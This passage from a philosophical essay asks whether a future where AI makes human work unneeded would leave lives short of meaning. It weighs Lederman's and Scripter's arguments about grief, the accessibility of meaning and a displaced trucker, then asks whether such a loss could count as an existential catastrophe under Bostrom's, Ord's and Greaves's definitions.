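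Luo's story is a good reason not to overestimate how much meaning people get from their jobs. It is less relevant to the contented future, where people could lose every kind of work that others need from them, because a man who hates his factory job may still want his children to need him.

Lederman expects love, new works of art and the projects people choose for themselves to "more than compensate" for the loss, along with wonders that nobody can enjoy yet, such as seeing Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars more than twice as tall as Everest. Lederman is adding up gains and losses here, but without putting numbers on them.

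But people already have love, art and hobbies. Savings that someone had all along don't make up for the loss of a salary, and for the same reason, it isn't enough for Lederman that these goods would survive. People would need more of them than they have now, or better ones. That is plausible for people who now work sixty hours a week and hardly see their children, and for those who would otherwise die young, but less plausible for someone who already has plenty of time for family and friends and also loves her work.

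In notebooks from 1844, Karl Marx described how people realise their nature by producing what others need. On that view, people could not be fully human if their work were no longer needed. Lederman calls laments about this loss "misplaced machismo" and says it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's need because you can no longer be the hero.

The charge of selfishness is fair against anyone who would prefer patients to stay ill. It also counts heavily against ranking meaning above happiness, since that rule could require us to keep diseases for the sake of the people who treat them. But it doesn't apply to a nurse who is delighted that the wards are empty and still misses her work, or to a pessimist who is worried about other people, such as a doctor who wonders what her patients will do with the long, healthy lives AI has given them. Even when a complaint is selfish, the person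 making it may have lost something of value.

Lederman is in the nurse's position. He expects to grieve for needed work while believing that the world may be much better without it. He compares this to what he saw in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once so important there that one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees, and the local dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried, seasoned and boiled. Young people no longer speak these dialects. Old people grieve for the dialects, but Lederman doesn't hear them wishing they could go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal.

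He told a reader of the essay he wanted to show that many people's negative attitude to such a future is personal grief, not a well-founded belief that it would be worse. The dialect example does show that people can grieve for something and rightly not want it back, but it doesn't show that losing needed work is the same kind of loss. The people of Val Camonica gave up one way of speaking and kept another, so they were never without a language.

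### Why other sources of meaning might not help

Lederman asks whether the future would contain enough good things to make up for the loss, and Scripter (2026) asks whether the people who suffer the loss could make use of them. Scripter accepts that there are many sources of meaning besides paid work, that some may be better, and that work matters so much to people today partly because societies are organised around it. But he thinks it does not follow that people who lose their work can simply find meaning elsewhere.

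One reason is that meaning is embedded in a society. Where a steady job marks someone as a respectable adult, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as failures, even if there are many clubs they could join. The other reason is that meaning is what Scripter calls "thick", because it builds up over a person's life. He draws on Bernard Williams, who used the term "ground projects" for the undertakings that give people a reason to go on living, and on philosophers who think a life has meaning when it expresses an identity the person values. People can't acquire such a project or identity just by deciding to.

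Scripter gives the example of a long-distance truck driver who has driven for 25 years, thinks of himself as a trucker and loves life on the road. If self-driving trucks replace him, he could learn the guitar or volunteer at a school, which may be excellent sources of meaning for other people. But he may have no interest in either, and the habits that suited him to long days alone in a cab may make him a poor fit for a classroom. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem: a source of meaning can exist without being available to a particular person. A basic income would pay the man's rent but wouldn't solve this problem.

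Scripter introduces two terms for such losses. A *meaning whack* is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life. A *meaning wipe* is the loss of an entire kind of source, such as a role, a skill or an activity.

A meaning whack can happen without a meaning wipe, and a wipe without a whack. If a driver injures his back and has to stop work, he suffers a meaning whack, but other people still drive trucks, and he might find a job in the depot among people he knows. Lederman describes something close to a wipe without a whack. The Victorian mathematician William Shanks calculated π to hundreds of places by hand and spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. About sixty years after his death, a machine could have produced the table in a day. Shanks never had to give up that kind of work, though it has since disappeared.

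AI could cause both at once. Scripter argues that the speed of the change would make it hard for people to adapt, and its scale would make it hard to find anything similar to do. He is therefore sympathetic to proposals to slow AI down. Slower change would prevent many whacks, though not the wipe. For example, if self-driving trucks arrived over forty years instead of five, most of today's drivers could retire before the work ran out.

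The argument applies only to people who have built their lives around their work. Someone who drives a truck for the money and can't wait to stop may lose no meaning, which fits the evidence that people who retire by choice do much better than those who are forced to. Scripter also accepts that some people will adapt easily and others will develop new projects with time, but he concludes that nothing guarantees this and that some people will never do either.

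Scripter and Lederman agree about a good deal, and Scripter quotes Lederman on grief and on how hard it would be to live through a century of change in five years. But Scripter's paper shows a problem with the word "compensate". Suppose the trucker's meaning score falls from 6 to 1 and his granddaughter's happiness rises from 5 to 10. The total is the same, but nobody has compensated the trucker. A view that adds up everyone's scores can imply that such a change was worth making, even though he has lost most of what gave his life meaning.

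### People who never knew the earlier world

Scripter limits his argument to a transitional period in which many people have lost their jobs while many others still have theirs. He accepts Lederman's suggestion that future generations who have never known work may have nothing to lament. The trucker's granddaughter, for example, will never think of herself as a trucker. She will build her identity around what her own world offers, perhaps music, friends and climbing, and on Scripter's account these could give her as much meaning as trucking gave her grandfather.

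In one sense, people born into the contented future lose nothing, because they can't lose what they never had. But people can lack something important without having lost it or missing it, as the young man who grew up in a monastery may. So neither the granddaughter's contentment nor her grandfather's grief settles whether her life is short of meaning.

Lederman's discussion of dialects also applies here, though he doesn't say so. A child in Val Camonica who speaks only Italian lacks the old words for chestnuts, but she can still joke, argue and tell stories. If being needed is one source of meaning among several, people in the contented future are like her. They are more like a child who never learns to speak if meaning depends on making a difference that nobody else would have made. On Danaher's theory they would be somewhere in between, since they could still bring about some valuable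 results for each other.

A change this large would also affect who is born. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that even trivial actions can change the identities of future people. If AI hadn't transformed the world, the granddaughter's parents might never have met. She would then never have existed, so she can't complain that she would have had a more meaningful life without AI. We can still compare the lives people would lead in different futures, even if the people would be different. If the meaning in their lives matters, a future with less of it is worse in that respect, though no individual has a grievance.

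We should respond differently to the transition and to what follows it. Time, money and a slower pace could help the trucker. They wouldn't help his granddaughter if her life lacked meaning, because the speed of the change wouldn't be the cause. There would also be many more people like her than like him.

### Whether the loss could be an existential catastrophe

A permanent shortage of meaning would affect every later generation, and philosophers who study the long-term future call threats of the worst losses of that kind existential risks. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes losing that potential as getting locked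 into a bad set of futures. These could include a civilisation that survives intact but has little or no value.

Neither definition requires people to be unhappy. Bostrom's includes futures in which humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. "Dismally" means that people realise only a small part of the value they could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put this right. One of his examples is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient. If meaning is such an ingredient, a future in which people are content but their lives lack meaning fits this example. Greaves agrees that a big enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

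The misery of the transition wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calculates that if Earth remains habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people, at least 10 million billion human lives are still to come. The roughly 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number. Even if they all lost every source of meaning, nearly all of humanity's potential would remain, provided that later generations lived well. That would be no comfort to the trucker, but it means that any existential catastrophe would have to affect later generations, who never knew the earlier world.

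Whether their lives fall far enough short depends on the rule for combining the two values. For someone who adds up the scores in the table, the contented future is the best of the three and wastes nothing. If its meaning score were 0.3 instead of 3, its total would be 10.3, against 12 for the shared future, a loss of about 14%. On the ranking rule, the fall in meaning from the frozen future's 6 matters most. That loss is 50% with the original score of 3 and 95% with a score of 0.3.

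Greaves suggests 90% as a possible threshold for a catastrophe, but says 50% would also be reasonable. Ord's standard is stricter. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as requiring that the greater part of our potential is gone "and very little remains". The paper proposes a separate category for smaller permanent losses, which can still be important. A contented future in which people kept half their meaning would, at worst, belong in that category.

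Under the minimum rule, a future below the minimum ranks below every future that meets it, but this ranking doesn't determine how much value the future contains. To conclude that nearly everything had been lost, we would have to believe that a cheerful life with friends, music and good health is worth hardly more than no life at all merely because it contains too little meaning, which is very hard to believe. People can consistently believe that the contented future would be a serious mistake but not nearly as bad as extinction.

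A hedonist can also call the contented future a catastrophe, but for its lack of happiness rather than meaning. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, a classical utilitarian might consider a world in which everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people do today a dystopia, because it would contain only a tiny part of the happiness that was possible.

The loss would also have to be permanent. In the contented future AI's superiority is permanent, but people might still be able to tell it to stop. They could close the automated hospitals and train doctors again. Patients would then really need those doctors, but some would die whom AI would have saved. Few people who understood this would think it right to go ahead. Moral reasons might therefore make the loss of some needed work permanent, even if people were physically able to reverse it. Other changes would do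 much less harm. A town could run its own affairs or teach its own children, and accept slightly worse results.

People would also have to want to reverse the loss. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever falling, and thinks that such a small chance of escape shouldn't stop us from calling it an existential catastrophe. If contented people could restore what they had lost but had only a 1% chance of ever choosing to, the loss would be nearly as lasting. Unlike them, though, the victims of a dictatorship want to escape and can't. If contented people understood what being needed had been like and still preferred their own lives, that would be some evidence that they weren't missing much, but the evidence would be much weaker if they had never had any way to find out. Ord calls a future a "desired dystopia" if most of the people living in it want it, and one of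 his examples is a world that forever fails to recognise some important kind of harm.

Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on what to ask for, he says, they might choose a dismally flawed future without realising it. Because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, he recommends that humanity keep its options open and improve its ability to recognise value. This advice seems sound for the contented future too, since we don't know whether meaning is a separate value or how much happiness it is worth. Following it would require people to keep their skills as well as the right to switch AI off. If they gradually stopped practising medicine and science, as *All Play and No Work?* predicts of science, a later generation that wanted to take up needed work again might find that nobody knew how to do it.
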